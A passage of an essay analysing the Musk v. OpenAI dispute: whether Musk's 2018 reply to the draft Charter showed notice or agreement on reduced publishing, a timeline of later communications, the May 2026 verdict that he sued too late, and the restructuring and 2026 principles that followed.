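The reply may be evidence of notice or agreement, but whether there was a binding duty is a separate question. Suppose a landlord writes to a tenant that she expects to close the building's swimming pool more often for safety inspections, and he replies, "Sounds fine". He has notice of the closures and has arguably agreed to them, but whether she owed him a pool depends on the lease. If she later closes the pool and rents the space to a gym, his reply doesn't help her much, because he accepted closures for safety inspections.

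Altman's email is strong evidence that Musk had notice that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing. Musk's two-word reply within the hour doesn't prove that he read the draft to the end, but he had the full text, and courts often ask what people had reason to know as well as what they actually knew. But the draft did not mention withholding research to stay ahead of competitors or giving one company an exclusive license.

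The reply is weaker as evidence of agreement, but still useful to OpenAI. Musk was asked for his thoughts and raised no objection to a document forecasting less openness. Together with his "Yup" of 2016, this makes it hard to believe he thought OpenAI had promised to share everything forever. But the forecast gave safety as the reason for publishing less, so his reply does not show that he approved of secrecy for other reasons.

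The email is very weak evidence of a binding duty. Musk and OpenAI exchanged nothing that looks like a contract, and an informal approval could not amend the certificate. The email also cannot show the terms of most of his gifts, because he made them before he saw the draft. He gave roughly $38 million, a little under $10 million of it after he left the board.

Musk could have used the email too. In it, OpenAI gave him, a major donor, only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, and he kept paying the rent for another two and a half years. If he could prove that OpenAI's leaders already expected to publish less for commercial reasons as well, the email would help him argue that they had misled him.

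### The sentence and the argument about time

It is unclear whether Musk or OpenAI cited the publishing sentence in court. OpenAI left the April Charter email out of the timeline it published in December 2024, which skips from Musk's departure in February 2018 to his demand in December 2018 for "billions per year". In her decision of early 2026, Gonzalez Rogers summarized what OpenAI had told Musk in 2018 and 2019 without mentioning the email. Both sides filed far more evidence than either account includes, so these omissions do not show that the sentence went uncited.

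The sentence would have been relevant to a motion of October 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide Musk's main claims without a trial. OpenAI disputed his fraud claim, arguing that nobody had made a false statement he could sue over, that he had not justifiably relied on one, and that he had missed a three-year deadline. An email telling Musk in 2018 to expect less publishing could have supported the arguments about reliance and the deadline. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion, and the case went to trial in April 2026.

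But OpenAI had better evidence than the Charter for the argument about the deadline, because Musk had received or written several other messages about the company's direction.

| Date | What happened | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever writes that OpenAI should become less open; Musk replies "Yup" | Openness |
| 2 April 2018 | Altman sends the draft Charter; Musk replies "Sounds fine" | Openness, for safety reasons |
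| 23 April 2018 | Zilis tells Musk that OpenAI plans to sell equity with a fixed maximum return | Profit |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends draft terms for OpenAI LP; Musk does not reply | Profit |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends the draft announcement of OpenAI LP; Musk does not reply | Profit, and the Charter's priority |
| September 2020 | Musk comments publicly on Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 | Openness and profit |
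| 23 October 2022 | Musk texts Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation is "a bait and switch" | Profit |

OpenAI's account of the 2019 exchange slightly favors the company. OpenAI wrote that it sent Musk an advance copy of the announcement and that his "only feedback" was a request to be explicit that he had no financial interest in the for-profit company. The emails show that he sent this request five days later, above a forwarded Bloomberg article on the news. He was reacting to press coverage and had not commented on the draft.

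The most damaging entry for Musk is his September 2020 comment that the license "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". This is close to the complaint he took to court in 2024, so he had evidently noticed both the closure and what he believed was its cause by 2020. In it he publicly objected to the closure itself, whereas the Charter could show only that he had received a forecast of less publishing, for a reason he did not later complain about. Microsoft's executives noticed the comment. According to notes of an October 2020 meeting, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to "think through" Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

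Musk replied, reasonably, that he knew the outline but not the details. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him either how high the limit on profits was (OpenAI set it "north of $250 billion") or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its assets. A donor can see that a laboratory has become less open without knowing that it has moved its research into another company. But it is difficult to see what more Musk needed to learn about OpenAI's openness after September 2020.

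### The verdict of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury of nine found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for only two hours. Their role was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

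According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had to show that the harm Musk complained of had occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second, and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates are three and two years, respectively, before he filed the federal case. Musk made his "opposite of open" comment before all three dates and sent his "bait and switch" text after them.

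The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, and were told on the verdict form to skip the remaining questions on a claim if he had not. They therefore never considered whether a charitable trust existed, whether it included a duty to be open, or whether OpenAI had broken it. People who cite the verdict as proof that OpenAI was entitled to become closed are mistaken, and so is Musk when he treats the theft of a charity as an established fact. The Decoder (2026) quotes him calling the verdict a "calendar technicality" and insisting that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had done it.

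The verdict also doesn't show that Musk agreed to OpenAI's secrecy, because he could have known about it, objected to it, and still waited too long to sue.

Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal. American courts usually allow an appeal only when the whole case is over, and this one was not, so on the same day he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal immediately. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, written in Chinese after 10 August, she had not yet entered that judgment and he had not yet filed a notice of appeal.

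The rest of the case concerns competition more than the mission. Musk and his AI company, xAI, accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out competitors, for instance through investor restrictions and exclusive licensing. OpenAI has counterclaims. In June the judge expressed doubt about Musk's remaining claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked both sides for fuller arguments. On 1 July she appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to help the parties reach a "just, speedy and inexpensive resolution", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. A settlement could end the dispute without any court having ruled on OpenAI's promises of openness.

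If Musk appeals, he will probably have difficulty. The judge noted that the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such rulings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances. Even if Musk won the appeal, the case would probably just go back for a decision on whether the trust existed.

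### Former employees and the attorneys general

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. They argued that the nonprofit's control over the company was essential to its mission, and that OpenAI had used its commitments to recruit and reassure its staff. Their complaints were harder to dismiss as self-interested than those of Musk, who was competing with OpenAI by 2023.

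Their brief is better evidence than Musk's email of how people inside OpenAI understood the Charter. Hao reported that OpenAI tied employees' pay partly to the Charter, which gave them good reason to treat it as a set of promises, whatever its legal standing. But the brief was about who should control OpenAI, not how much it should publish. Anyone who joined after April 2018 could have read in the Charter that OpenAI would probably publish less, so they had little reason to feel deceived when it did. They had more reason if the cause turned out to be competition rather than safety.

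In an open letter of April 2025, the campaign Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The campaign's name comes from the certificate, in which OpenAI stated that it was not organized "for the private gain of any person". The certificate was a sensible text to choose because attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's legal purposes, whereas a forecast on a website gives them little to enforce. The clause about private gain is also much firmer than the certificate's clause about open-sourcing "when applicable".

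OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In October it completed a revised restructuring, after both attorneys general negotiated conditions and agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The corporation's stated purpose is the mission from the Charter's first sentence.

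One condition of the settlement uses the phrase "safety and security", which also appears in the publishing sentence. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. If withholding a dangerous paper counts as such a question, the directors must ignore profit when they decide it. They can consider profit when the reason for withholding a paper is commercial, such as keeping a competitor from copying it. In 2018 the difference between the two reasons was mostly a matter of honesty toward readers, but since October 2025 it may also have legal consequences. The condition does not require OpenAI to publish anything or give outsiders a way to check how it classifies its reasons.

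### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, the day before jury selection in Musk's trial, Altman published *Our principles* on OpenAI's website. He organized the company's commitments under democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He used none of the Charter's four headings, although "democratization" covers some of the same ground as "Broadly distributed benefits". The date alone is poor evidence that Altman wrote the document with the trial in mind.

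Discussing openness, Altman recalled that OpenAI had worried about "releasing the weights" of GPT-2. The Charter's 2018 forecast was about publishing research rather than releasing weights, so Altman was neither repeating nor withdrawing it.

OpenAI did not formally replace the Charter with the new principles, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. The company had not explained which of the two prevails if they conflict. The 2018 sentence therefore remained OpenAI's stated expectation about publishing, although three years earlier, in the GPT-4 report, the company had also cited competition as a reason for withholding details. Because the sentence was unchanged, new readers could still believe that safety and security were the only reasons OpenAI expected to publish less.
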